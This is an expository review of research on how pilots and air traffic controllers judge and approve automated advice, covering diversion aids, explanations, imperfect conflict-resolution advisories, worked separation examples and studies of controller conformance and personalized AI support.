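The recommendation may not have been the only cause of the poor decisions. The runways at Berlin were slightly wet, and all three AI versions highlighted this in red. Pilots with the baseline version dismissed the wet runways in a few words or didn't mention them. Pilots who saw the highlights also considered the runways safe, but many found the red hard to ignore. One said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good." Half of the pilots with continuous support chose Hanover without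 any recommendation to do so. As with the icing aid, information alone could lead a pilot to a poor decision, but here the information was correct.

### When agreement was reasonable

The other two scenarios show why the baseline group matters. In one, an engine failed soon after takeoff from Geneva, and the system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. Thirty of the 32 pilots went there. The researchers had intended this because they wanted pilots to begin with some trust in the system.

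In the other, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the system recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected resistance because four pilots they had consulted beforehand preferred Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife. Yet 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Seven of the eight baseline pilots did too, which suggests that the others were not simply deferring to the computer. Fourteen pilots said they would generally have preferred Faro but chose Casablanca because it saved ten minutes.

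Recommendations also saved less time than one might expect. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds faster than the baseline group, those with continuous support 99 seconds faster, and those with both 119 seconds faster. The three aided groups did not differ reliably from each other, and the 85-second advantage fell just short of statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues think pilots spent much of the saved time checking the recommendation.

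In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this difference was also not statistically significant. Many of them had already picked Casablanca during normal flight in case something urgent happened, so they only needed the recommendation to confirm their plan.

When Hamburg closed, decision times did not differ reliably between the versions. The pilots were not in a hurry, but those who chose Hanover didn't think of the traffic. Like the pilots who sent a flight between two Texas thunderstorms, they needed a reason to consider something the computer had left out.

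The combined version was fast, and only three of eight pilots chose Hanover. With groups this small, however, the difference between three and six could well be chance, so the result doesn't establish that the combined version is best. The preparation that helped over the Atlantic was less useful near Hamburg, because pilots had mostly planned for an emergency that required a quick landing.

### Whether explanations help pilots refuse bad advice

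A common remedy for bad advice is to have the system explain its advice. An explanation can show the pilot that the system weighed a factor badly, but it is much less likely to reveal a factor that the system left out. The recommendation version of the diversion aid partly explained its advice by listing its criteria and highlighting those that an airport failed to meet. This could not expose the problem with Hanover, because traffic wasn't one of the criteria.

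Sadler, Battiste and colleagues (2016) tested explanations more directly in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. Their experiment at NASA used the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, software that recommends diversions. NASA was developing it as part of a plan to fly airliners with fewer pilots on board and more help from the ground. In each of six scenarios, twelve airline pilots played ground operators who had to find landing sites for six aircraft at a time, under time pressure.

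In some scenarios, the planner gave only a recommended runway and basic facts such as its length and distance. In others, it added the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt. In the fullest version, it also gave the reasons behind that estimate, such as conditions along the route or on the approach. The best option had at least an 80 percent chance of success for half of the aircraft and a 40 to 65 percent chance for the rest.

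The pilots trusted the planner most when it gave the full explanation and least when it gave none. They also checked less when it gave an explanation. They looked at the airport's weather broadcast or the approach charts for 62 to 65 percent of recommendations that came without an explanation, but for 28 to 44 percent of those that came with the success estimate, alone or with the reasons. For low-risk aircraft, how often they looked at other airports also dropped, from 74 percent of the time to about 37 percent. For high-risk aircraft, they looked at other airports about three-quarters of the time with or without an explanation.

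This was a sensible way to divide their attention. A pilot with six aircraft to land should spend the time on those in most danger, and an accurate estimate shows which ones they are. But the estimate comes from the same calculation as the recommendation, so an outdated wind report could lead the planner to recommend the wrong runway and also give it a reassuring score. Pilots could catch the mistake by checking the current weather broadcast, but those who saw scores were much less likely to check it.

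The written reasons had little apparent effect. Pilots who saw them checked about as much as pilots who saw only the estimate. In an interview afterwards, one pilot suggested, as an improvement, effectively the same decision method the planner already used.

Sadler and colleagues wrote in their abstract that agreement with the planner increased with the amount of explanation, but their statistical test found no significant effect. Agreement was between 73 and 95 percent in every condition, which left little room for an increase. More importantly, they never gave pilots deliberately bad advice. The planner always recommended the best available option by its own calculations, so the experiment can show that explanations reduced checking, but not whether pilots would have accepted more errors as a result.

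Experiments outside aviation have tested that, with discouraging results. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarizes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75 percent of trials. Some people saw only its overall advice, while others also saw an explanation and separate advice based on each type of input. The people who saw more followed correct advice more often (77.4 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4 percent, compared with 43.8 percent).

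For every 100 pieces of advice, that works out to about seven fewer false rejections and two more wrong acceptances. The total number of good decisions went up, which is an improvement if both mistakes are equally harmful. But the result is worse overall if accepting wrong advice does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting sound advice. This is probably true of many decisions on a flight deck, since a pilot who rejects a sound recommendation can often find another acceptable option. People in the experiment had become more willing to agree with the advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

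Zhang and colleagues cite one experiment in which explanations made people rely less on wrong advice, but they doubt that its conditions often hold in practice. They think showing the system's confidence in each recommendation is more promising. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting trust calibration*, tried this with a version of the icing aid that continually updated its confidence in its judgment. A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 70 percent of the time can't tell which messages to doubt. The updates helped pilots match their trust to the aid's reliability at that moment. Showing confidence also has limits, because a system can be confident in a wrong recommendation.

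In *Beyond Recommendations*, 17 pilots asked what exactly the system's figures included, such as whether the flying time covered the approach and whether the remaining fuel included the final reserve. Only three wondered why the system had recommended a particular airport. Answers to questions about the figures could help a pilot notice what is missing from them. The general warning that the system ignored anything outside the table wasn't enough for the pilots who chose Hanover. A specific note beside the recommendation, saying that it took no account of diverted traffic, might have worked better, but *Beyond Recommendations* didn't test one. Designers can also only write such notes about omissions they know of.

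Some pilots also edited the system's criteria to see how its recommendations changed. They learned something about how it worked, but several kept relaxing the criteria until it recommended the airport they already favored, then took that as confirmation. A recommendation obtained this way is very weak evidence that the choice is right. One pilot who couldn't get the system to recommend their preferred airport reconsidered the decision, which was a better use of the system.

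The pilots also suggested hiding the recommendation until they had made their own decision. One compared this to good crew practice, in which the captain lets the first officer suggest an airport first, because a first officer who has heard the captain's choice will probably agree with it. In other research that Zhang and colleagues review, showing advice later reduced overreliance, but people disliked the delay and got no help while they were deciding. The continuous version of the aid was meant to provide that help.

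### Advice from machine learning and language models

The diversion aids in these experiments used fixed formulas, so their designers could list every factor the formulas used. Newer systems learn from data or use language models. In *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026) surveyed professional pilots about emergency diversions, expanded the answers into 7,140 labeled scenarios, and trained models to choose airports as pilots would. They compared neural networks with models that use readable rules. Such rules would let a pilot see why the system preferred one airport, but if the training scenarios left out a factor, such as traffic from a closed airport, the rules would leave it out too.

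Researchers have mostly tested the newer cockpit aids for usefulness and speed. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes a language model that gives advice during simulated flights, with an initial evaluation by professional pilots. In *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), a small group of pilots prepared a virtual-reality cockpit for flight. A language model adjusted its visual, spoken and written guidance to their mental workload, and they finished faster than with a paper checklist. Speed is a poor measure of how well pilots judge advice before approving it, because a pilot who follows a wrong instruction without checking it also finishes quickly. To find out how pilots handle wrong advice, experimenters would have to include some deliberately, as Sarter and Schroeder did.

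*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) gives some idea of which mistakes to plant. It tested language-model agents on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit and compared their actions with the handbook for the particular aircraft. The agents sometimes left out steps, and their omissions weren't always consistent when they repeated a task. They also made mistakes when their general knowledge of flying didn't match what the specific aircraft required.

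A pilot asked to approve such a procedure could easily miss either kind of error. When a step is missing, nothing on the screen looks wrong, as when altitude restrictions vanished from the flight computer in Olson's work. And a step that is right for most aircraft will sound right to an experienced pilot. In icing, for example, pulling back is the correct response to a tail stall but dangerous when the wing has stalled. To catch the error, the pilot would need to know the procedure for that aircraft well enough not to need the advice, or have time to check the handbook.

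## Controllers and conflict advice that is sometimes wrong

Controllers also receive computer advice, and it can be harder to check than the advice pilots get. A diversion aid makes a recommendation about one flight, but a controller has to judge a resolution advisory against all the other traffic nearby.

In an American design from the early 1990s, the controller received each advisory as a text message with a single solution. The controller had to notice the message, read it, decide, and then pass the instruction to the pilot.

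Trapsilawati, Li and Liu (2023), in *Ergonomics Considerations in Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution*, give the international minimum separation for aircraft under surveillance as 5 nautical miles horizontally. Below about 29,000 feet, the vertical minimum is 1,000 feet. Two aircraft lose separation only if they break both limits at once, so a controller can fix a conflict by moving them apart horizontally or vertically.

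### A climb that solves one conflict and creates another

Suppose three aircraft are flying at 420 knots, which is 7 nautical miles per minute. The paths of two of them, A and B, cross at right angles.

| Aircraft | Altitude | Direction | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24,000 feet | West | 56 miles from the crossing point |
| B | 24,000 feet | South | 60 miles from the crossing point |
| C | 25,000 feet | East | 70 miles ahead of A, flying straight toward it |

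A reaches the crossing point in eight minutes, when B is still 4 miles from it. They come within 5 miles of each other just before then and pass about 2.8 miles apart. The software detects this and advises the controller to have A climb to 25,000 feet.

The controller should first check that the climb separates A from B. At 1,000 feet per minute, the climb takes one minute, so A will be 1,000 feet above B long before they meet.

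Next the controller must check for other aircraft in the way. A and C were going to pass 1,000 feet apart vertically, which is legal. After the climb they are at the same altitude and closing at 14 miles per minute, so they will come within 5 miles of each other in about 4 minutes and 40 seconds. The climb resolves a conflict nearly eight minutes away but creates a head-on one less than five minutes away, which researchers call a secondary conflict.

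The maneuver also has to suit the flow of traffic. Westbound aircraft at these altitudes normally fly at even thousands of feet and eastbound ones at odd thousands. Even if C weren't there, the climb would put A at an altitude normally used by aircraft flying the opposite way, and the controller would have to keep watching for oncoming traffic until A changed altitude again.

A climb to 26,000 feet would be better, but A must reach that altitude before it comes within 5 miles of C. The climb takes two minutes, so it must start within about 2 minutes and 40 seconds. The controller spends some of that time reading the advisory, checking it, calling the pilot and listening to the readback. If the controller takes too long, the remaining choice might be to let C pass first, which leaves about two and a half minutes to get A above B. Time pressure therefore shortens the check and removes some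 of the alternatives to a bad proposal.

The problem with C is not easy to see on the controller's screen. Wickens (2021) points out in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* that the radar display shows traffic from above and does not depict altitude graphically. A and C appear to be flying at each other before the climb and look exactly the same after it, so the controller can tell a safe pass from a collision course only by the altitude figures.

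### Reliability, traffic and time

Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017), in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, tested what happens when an aid's advice leads to secondary conflicts. Twenty-four participants controlled simulated traffic, half at medium density and half at high density. Each worked without the aid, with a reliable aid, and with two unreliable versions, in which the secondary conflict followed after either a short or a longer time.

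The aid improved performance and reduced workload compared with working by hand, without reducing participants' awareness of the traffic. These benefits held at both traffic densities and even when the advice was sometimes wrong. The 2023 review by Trapsilawati and colleagues gives a slightly more cautious account of the same experiment, reporting that performance fell when the aid made errors but stayed above the level participants reached by hand.

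Participants trusted the unreliable aid less but depended on it just as much. That may have been sensible, because an aid that is usually right is still useful to someone who doubts some of its advice. It would be worrying if participants had become more suspicious of the aid in general but still approved the same wrong advisories. An overall measure of dependence can't distinguish these possibilities. Ideally, participants would rely less on the wrong advisories and just as much on the sound ones.

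The finding about time doesn't contradict Olson and Sarter's finding that hurried pilots detected fewer conflicts, because a short time to the secondary conflict isn't the same as a short time to decide. When the secondary conflict is sooner, the controller has less time to repair a mistake, but the third aircraft is also closer when the advisory appears, and so perhaps harder to overlook. In the example, a controller would be more likely to think of C if it were 30 miles ahead of A instead of 70.

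The evidence on traffic load is weaker than the evidence on the aid itself. Each participant tried every aid condition, so the researchers could compare people with themselves, but they compared medium and high traffic between two groups of twelve. With groups that small, an aid could be noticeably less helpful in heavy traffic without the difference showing up reliably. Most of the studies in the 2023 review that examined traffic density found that controllers' mental workload rose with it, although one found no difference.

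It is also unclear how closely these participants resemble working controllers. When Wickens later combined the results of two such experiments, he described all 48 participants as having prior experience of air traffic control, which is a looser standard than holding a license. Somewhat reassuringly, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) found in *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control* that the aid helped both novice and professional controllers, even when it was imperfect.

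### The first wrong advisory

An average over many conflicts can hide what happens the first time a trusted aid fails. Wickens studied this first failure with 48 participants, who worked through several blocks of traffic with an aid that was always right. The aid then gave advice that would send an aircraft into the path of another. Counting that failure, it was right in five of six cases (83 percent).

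The participants did much better with correct advice than by hand, but their performance dropped sharply at the first failure. Wickens attributes drops like this to a loss of situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. People who rely on automation look less at the process behind it. They also remember less about a situation when they haven't worked out the response themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect.

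Wickens measured the share of conflicts that participants resolved without losing separation, so this drop can't be read as a miss rate. A participant who approved the climb, then saw C coming and ordered a turn to avoid it, would count as a success, while one who rejected the climb and chose a bad turn instead would count as a failure. This is a good measure of safety, but it combines the decision to approve with everything the controller did afterwards.

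Half of the participants had a vertical situation display, the side view that Olson recommended for pilots. It would show A's proposed climb as a line rising to C's altitude, with C coming the other way. Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, reported that the awareness participants gained from the display offset the loss of performance at the first failure by 30 percent. This may mean 30 percentage points. If it means 30 percent of the loss, most of the loss remained, which would fit poorly with Wickens's description of a large reduction.

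Either way, the estimate is rough. Each person can have only one first failure, so the 24 people with the display and the 24 without it provide at most 24 results per group, and one person's result changes the group's score by about four percentage points.

The explanation is still convincing because the display shows what makes the advice wrong. Similarly, the MIT pilots caught nearly all the storms because they could see the route and the storm on one map. Not every display would have this effect. The vertical display reduced controllers' workload, but the 2023 review describes other experiments in which a display of predicted trajectories increased it, perhaps because it cluttered the screen.

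Letting people change a proposal may also help them stay aware of the traffic. In *Conflict Resolution Automation and Pilot Situation Awareness*, Dao, Brandt and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pilots resolved traffic conflicts in two-minute scenarios. When the pilots could evaluate a computer's solution but not modify it, they were less aware of the situation than when they worked out a solution by hand. When they could accept or revise the computer's solution, they were as aware as when they worked by hand. The experiment tested pilots rather than controllers, and the scenarios were short, but the result suggests an easy improvement to a resolution advisory, which is to let the controller revise it. A controller who could change "climb to 25,000" to "climb to 26,000" would have a reason to think about which altitude was best.

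### Why an imperfect aid can still be worth having

In the 2021 paper, Trapsilawati and colleagues reported that the aid improved conflict resolution by 13.7 percent and reduced workload by 46.4 percent compared with working by hand. An aid can produce gains this large even if people sometimes follow it into a new conflict.

Suppose a controller faces 120 conflicts and resolves 80 percent of them, or 96, without an aid. An aid that is right five times out of six would give 100 correct advisories and 20 wrong ones. Suppose the controller resolves 91 percent of the conflicts with correct advice, an improvement about as large as Trapsilawati and colleagues found. That makes 91 successes, so the controller could fail to resolve 15 of the 20 conflicts with wrong advice and still match the 96 resolved without the aid.

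The 80 percent is an assumption, but the general relationship doesn't depend on it. Let *m* be the success rate by hand, *g* the rate with correct advice and *b* the rate with wrong advice. If *g* is greater than *b*, the aid improves the overall success rate when its advice is correct more than (*m* − *b*)/(*g* − *b*) of the time. In the example, the advice would have to be correct more than about 73 percent of the time for a controller who still succeeded in half of the cases with wrong advice, and more than about 88 percent for one who succeeded in none of them.

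Wickens gives a threshold of about 75 percent for aids that detect conflicts, a useful rule of thumb, but the formula shows why no single figure can apply to every task. At about 83 percent reliability, the icing aid would only have broken even, while the conflict aid was worth having. This is probably because controllers have more time to correct a mistake. In the example, a controller who approves the climb into C's path still has more than four minutes to notice and undo it, whereas a pilot who pulls back in a wing stall on approach may have only seconds.

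The same arithmetic means that a good overall result is little evidence that approval works as a safeguard. The result compares controllers with and without an aid, so the aid's correct advice could account for the whole improvement. In the example, if the correct advisories always worked when carried out, the aid acting alone would resolve 100 of the 120 conflicts, while the controller who breaks even resolves 96. Approval would then make the result slightly worse, even though the controller did no worse than by hand. To find out whether this happens in practice, researchers have to compare approval with letting the automation act alone.

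An average also counts every conflict equally, which may not be how anyone would judge the results. A controller who follows a wrong advisory may create a conflict between two aircraft that would have passed each other safely if the controller had ignored the advice. An airline or a court might well judge that differently from a failure to resolve an existing conflict.

The benefit also depends on controllers accepting the advice when it is right. Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli had 34 controllers use a machine-learning aid that could tailor its advice to each of them, and acceptance varied with how closely the advice was personalized. Controllers who reject sound advice because they would have done something else lose some of the aid's benefit, however well they catch its errors.

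### Conflicts the software never mentions

In the studies so far, the software always found the conflict and proposed something, but it can also miss the conflict. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, studied this with experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of free flight. The pilots kept themselves apart, and the controllers were to step in only if separation fell below a set value. An automated aid helped the controllers detect conflicts.

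In the first experiment, the reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it than with it.

These controllers relied on an alert that failed, and they had no proposal to approve. Their error was a failure of monitoring, though people sometimes cite results like this as evidence that humans approve whatever a computer tells them. Monitoring failures need different remedies from approval failures. For example, a vertical display that illustrates the proposed maneuver can't help with a conflict for which the software proposes none.

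The study still matters for management by consent because approval protects people only from what the automation proposes. If the software in the example had overlooked A and B, the controller would have received no advisory to approve or reject. The aircraft could then have lost separation without any error appearing in the record of approvals. An aid that both detects and resolves conflicts can miss a conflict or propose a bad resolution, and the more a controller depends on it to find conflicts, the less protection the approval step provides.

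Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, found much the same pattern as Metzger and Parasuraman. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but their performance declined significantly when the automation was imperfect. They tended to do worse with an aid that missed conflicts than with one that gave false alarms, although the difference was marginal. If the difference is real, it would make sense, since a false alarm at least gives the controller something to look at and dismiss.

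Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers missed a conflict, but that result comes from a single conflict that the aid got wrong. Trapsilawati's participants benefited from an imperfect resolution aid, but their performance was measured over whole blocks of traffic in which the aid was mostly right. The resolution aid also looked bad when measured at its first failure, so the two studies don't show that bad alerts harm controllers and bad advice doesn't.

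Wickens expects the opposite. He compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. The more of the work automation takes over, the more it helps when it is right and the more it hurts when it is wrong. Advice on what to do takes over more of the work than an alert does, so wrong advice should do more harm than a wrong alert.

His clearest experimental support comes from a simulated robotic arm of the kind astronauts use. Participants steered it by hand, followed a guidance line or let an autopilot follow the line. After six trials in which everything worked, the last trial's line led toward a table, and the hazard warning also failed. The autopilot gave the best results in the normal trials and the worst in the last one. The guidance line also helped in the normal trials, and it did little harm when it failed. Wickens acknowledges that the air traffic experiments included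 failed advice but no failed alert, so the two have not yet been compared for controllers.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* found that participants were less likely to resolve a conflict the automation had missed when their workload or fatigue was above their own usual level. They were 1.75 times less likely for each unit of additional workload and 1.40 times less likely for each unit of additional fatigue. Participants whose workload was generally higher than others' did no worse, so a rating of someone's usual workload would be a poor guide to when they need help.

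The same participants were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a conflict the automation had missed for each unit that their trust in the automation rose above its usual level. This does not fit well with the usual view that trust makes people stop looking, or with a study in the 2023 review in which trainee controllers with higher trust were less aware of heavy traffic. It resembles Olson and Sarter's finding that pilots with low trust in automation detected fewer conflicts. One possible explanation is that trust rises when the work is going well, and people who are keeping up with the traffic are more likely to notice what the automation has missed. In that case, lowering controllers' trust would not make them better at finding these conflicts.

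## Controllers who reject their own solutions

Controllers can also reject advice that would have worked. Their refusal to accept software that resolves conflicts has hindered several attempts to introduce it. One suspected reason is that the software resolves conflicts differently from controllers. For example, a program may always choose the shortest detour, while many controllers prefer a turn they can order once and then stop watching.

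Westin's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), describes how he, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested what happens when that mismatch disappears. They needed advice with perfect conformance, meaning that it matched the solution the controller would have chosen. No software could guarantee that, so they recorded controllers' solutions and later presented them to the same controllers as a computer's advice.

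### Replaying a controller's work in disguise

Sixteen volunteers from the Shannon control center in Ireland took part. Twelve handled en-route traffic (aircraft between airports), three were finishing their training for that work, and one worked in a tower. They averaged only 2.5 years of experience.

In the first week, the controllers resolved conflicts by hand. Each scenario lasted two minutes, ran at four times normal speed, and contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, with other traffic as a distraction. All the aircraft flew at the same altitude, so the controllers could only turn them or change their speed. When a controller selected an aircraft, a ring around it showed in yellow or red which headings would lead to a conflict. Each controller unknowingly worked through four basic scenarios four times each. The researchers rotated the map and renamed the entry and exit points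 so that the repeats would look new.

The researchers then spent two weeks turning the recordings into advisories. A conforming advisory repeated what the controller had done in the same scenario. A non-conforming advisory used a colleague's solution, which also worked but moved a different aircraft or used a different maneuver. For instance, if a controller had turned aircraft B right, the non-conforming advisory might slow aircraft A.

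In the final week, the same controllers worked through the scenarios with what they believed was an automated aid. A beep announced each advisory, and an orange line or ring around one of the aircraft showed the proposed heading or speed. The controllers had fifteen seconds to accept or reject the advisory, and if they rejected it, they could solve the conflict their own way. Half of the advisories were conforming. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they hadn't recognized the conforming advisories as their own work.

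If the controller didn't answer an advisory in time, it expired in some runs (management by consent) and took effect in others (management by exception). Controllers seldom let the time run out, so the two arrangements were almost identical in practice, and Westin combined the results.

### How often they said no

| | Conforming | Non-conforming |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement (standard deviations from the average) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
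| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. Westin reports that the controllers rejected 64 of the 256 advisories that were based on their own solutions. That count implies 32 advisories per controller, half of them conforming, but he mentions only 16 when describing the procedure. The percentages are therefore safer to rely on than the counts.

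Overall, the controllers rejected about a third of the advisories, and all of these were false rejections because every advisory would have resolved the conflict. However, the researchers had told the controllers that the advice would always work but might not be the best solution, and had encouraged them to look for one they preferred. A controller who rejected a safe turn in favor of a slightly better one was following instructions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often controllers at work would refuse sound advice.

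The comparison between the two kinds of advisory also has a weakness, because controllers may have preferred common solutions to unusual ones, whoever thought of them. A controller's own solution is likely to be common, whereas the researchers picked the colleague's solution because it was different, so it was more likely to be unusual. Comparing each controller's own solution with an equally common one from a colleague would have separated a preference for common solutions from a preference for one's own.

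Traffic affected acceptance almost as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of advisories in the busy scenarios, which had 8 to 14 aircraft, and 57.0 percent in the quiet ones, which had 3 to 8. Westin suspects that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. That would be worrying for management by consent, because controllers would approve proposals more readily when they had less time to check them.

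A less worrying explanation is that advisories in the busy scenarios were more likely to match what the controllers would have done anyway, because controllers working by hand produced fewer different solutions to those scenarios (about 20 for each busy scenario and about 30 for each quiet one). The busy and quiet scenarios used different pairs of conflicts, so the experiment can't show whether the controllers were hurried or agreed with the advisories.

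### Why controllers disagreed with themselves

The simplest explanation for the rejected replays is that controllers don't always solve the same conflict the same way. Westin tested this with the recordings from the first week. He counted controllers as consistent if at least three of their four solutions to a scenario matched.

How many controllers were consistent depended on what counted as a match. Under one definition, solutions matched whenever the same aircraft passed ahead of the other. By that definition, fifteen controllers were consistent in one busy scenario and all sixteen in the other, but only thirteen were consistent in one quiet scenario and seven in the other. This is an easy test, since a controller who decided by tossing a coin would pass it five times in eight.

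Controllers were much less consistent about the details. In the scenario where seven of them regularly sent the same aircraft ahead, only one regularly gave the same kind of instruction, in the same direction, to the same aircraft. Yet the researchers had used these details to define a conforming advisory. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* also reports that some conforming advisories were averages of a controller's several attempts instead of exact copies.

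Many of the replays were therefore probably not what the controller would have done that day. This helps explain the 25 percent rejection rate, but it makes the 75 percent acceptance rate more puzzling, because the controllers seem to have accepted many solutions that they would not have produced again.

Some controllers may also have learned from the first session and rejected a solution they now thought poor. Controllers took 7.2 seconds to reject a colleague's solution, compared with 6.0 seconds for one of their own. Westin had expected them to reject a colleague's solution quickly because it would look wrong to them. He suggests that some of the rejected replays were worse matches than the colleagues' solutions.

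Another possibility is that controllers distrusted the source. To test this, the researchers gave five experienced Swedish controllers advice labeled as coming from either automation or another controller. Each controller received four advisories, a conforming and a non-conforming one under each label, and had thirty seconds to answer. They accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, rejecting only a conforming one labeled as automated.

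With so few controllers and almost no rejections, this experiment could have detected only a very large bias. In questionnaires, the controllers showed a slight preference for the human source. They thought its solutions were safer and more like their own, although the solutions under the two labels were identical.

Two of the five controllers said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. One explained that they "had no reason to distrust them". Westin also writes that "all participants did not inspect the conflict" before accepting, which could mean that none of them did or that some didn't. Either way, some approvals were uncritical. A record of approvals would have made these controllers look very cooperative, but it would not have shown whether they could recognize a bad advisory.

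The researchers also tested whether the display had made the advice hard to understand. Nine Swedish trainees used two versions of the ring. The simpler one showed which headings were unsafe at the aircraft's current speed. The fuller one showed the unsafe headings at every speed the aircraft could fly. It drew them as colored triangles whose shape also indicated where the other aircraft was.

The trainees accepted 13 of 18 advisories with each version of the display. They accepted 14 of 18 conforming advisories and 12 of 18 non-conforming ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They said the fuller display made it easier to understand why the aid suggested a solution, though they also found it more cluttered. Neither version explained why the aid chose one solution over another, so the experiment tested showing controllers the traffic more fully, and only indirectly tested explaining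 advice.

The trainees also tended to use more speed changes with the fuller display. The researchers had based the conforming advisories on solutions the trainees produced with the simpler display, so those advisories may no longer have matched what the trainees wanted to do. An aid trained on a controller's habits might need retraining whenever the display changes.

None of these follow-ups shows directly why the Shannon controllers rejected their own solutions. Inconsistency is the best-supported explanation, because it appears in the same controllers' recordings. The other two experiments used different people and were too small to rule out much.

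### MAHALO and advice fitted to individuals

A useful aid would have to apply a controller's habits to conflicts the controller has never seen. MAHALO, a later European project, tried to do this with machine learning. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, analyzed results from eighteen controllers in Italy and fourteen in Sweden. These controllers were far more experienced than the Shannon group, averaging 21 and 16.5 years respectively.

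Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, six scenarios six times each. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an automated agent that did the routine work and proposed a turn when two aircraft were in conflict. The agent gave three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the individual controller's habits. Group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. Optimized advice was designed to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation as possible, regardless of controllers' habits.

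The neural network could not reliably learn individual habits from so few examples, so the researchers worked out the personal advice themselves by looking for patterns in each controller's repeated solutions. MAHALO tested whether controllers liked personal advice, but it didn't show that a machine could learn to give it.

The main experiment used two of the scenarios, which the researchers called A and B.

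| Simulation | Which advice controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | Optimized, over personal and group |
| Italy, scenario B | Depended on how much the display explained |
| Sweden, scenario A | Personal and optimized, over group |
| Sweden, scenario B | Personal and group, over optimized |

Personal advice did well in Sweden, but in one Italian scenario the controllers preferred the optimized advice. With the simplest display, they even rated the optimized advice as closer to their own solutions than the personal advice was. The researchers' idea of a controller's style evidently left out something that mattered to the controllers.

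Controllers' responses to the advice may have depended on how much distance it left between aircraft. Controllers differ in how much they like to add to the 5-mile minimum. The optimized advice aimed for about 7 miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden, and controllers whose usual separation was closer to the target tended to respond better to the advice. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust settings like this target within limits. This seems better than having software guess their preferences, since most controllers in the study varied in which aircraft they turned and in which direction.

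The Italian and Swedish results also measure slightly different things. Controllers at both sites could alter the proposed turn before carrying it out, but only the Swedish group could reject it outright and move the other aircraft instead. Many controllers "nudged" an advisory by a few degrees. A yes-or-no choice would have hidden these small disagreements or turned some into false rejections.

### Explanations that lower agreement

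MAHALO also varied how much explanation controllers got with the advice. The basic display showed only the proposed heading. A second version added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and a third had both the diagram and a written explanation that included the intended separation.

The researchers expected more explanation to make controllers more favorable to the advice, but it had no overall effect, and controllers tended to be less favorable when given more explanation. In Italian scenario B, agreement with group advice was higher with more explanation, but agreement with personal and optimized advice was lower. Westin and colleagues think the details made it easier for controllers to notice when the intended separation differed from the one they preferred.

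The researchers conclude that explanations should help people decide whether advice suits the situation, which can mean rejecting more of it. This is a better aim for management by consent than raising acceptance. But the advice in MAHALO differed mainly in style, and the researchers did not plant unsafe advisories, so the drop in agreement doesn't show that controllers got better at finding errors, and they may only have become more particular about distances.

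In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers used such information to find a fault. They thought aloud while watching two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector. The display showed which other aircraft each agent treated as relevant. The controllers noticed that Hawk was allowing for a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, although their speeds differed by only 12 knots, and concluded that Hawk was too cautious.

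The controllers could find this fault because the display showed what the agent had taken into account. An aircraft missing from the display could in principle reveal a more dangerous fault, but a controller would have to notice that it was missing. The controllers were also observing the agents without having to approve each action, so they could concentrate on working out what was wrong.

That attention may not be available in ordinary work. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a tool for replaying how an agent classified each conflict, which strategy it chose and how its plan changed. The designers intend it for training and for reviewing scenarios afterwards, because so much detail would burden controllers during routine operations. But controllers would have to approve proposals during those operations, using a simpler display and whatever they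 had learned about the agent beforehand.

### When familiar advice is wrong

*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, another paper from MAHALO, sorts AI advice by whether it matches the controller's solution and whether the controller understands it. It uses the term "perfect AI" for AI whose advice meets both conditions. The paper describes AI that matches the controller as "doing the right thing", so it has no category for advice that matches the controller's habits but is wrong.

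Suppose a controller usually resolves crossing conflicts by turning one aircraft right, so that it passes behind the other. An aid that has learned this habit proposes the usual turn, but this time the turn leads toward a third aircraft. The controller needs to look for that aircraft but has little reason to, because the proposal is familiar. If the controller would have overlooked it when working by hand, the aid may repeat the mistake, and the same person then has to catch it before approving the turn. Westin, Borst and Hilburn acknowledge in their follow-up paper that conformance "says nothing about the quality of decisions" and will sometimes reproduce human errors.

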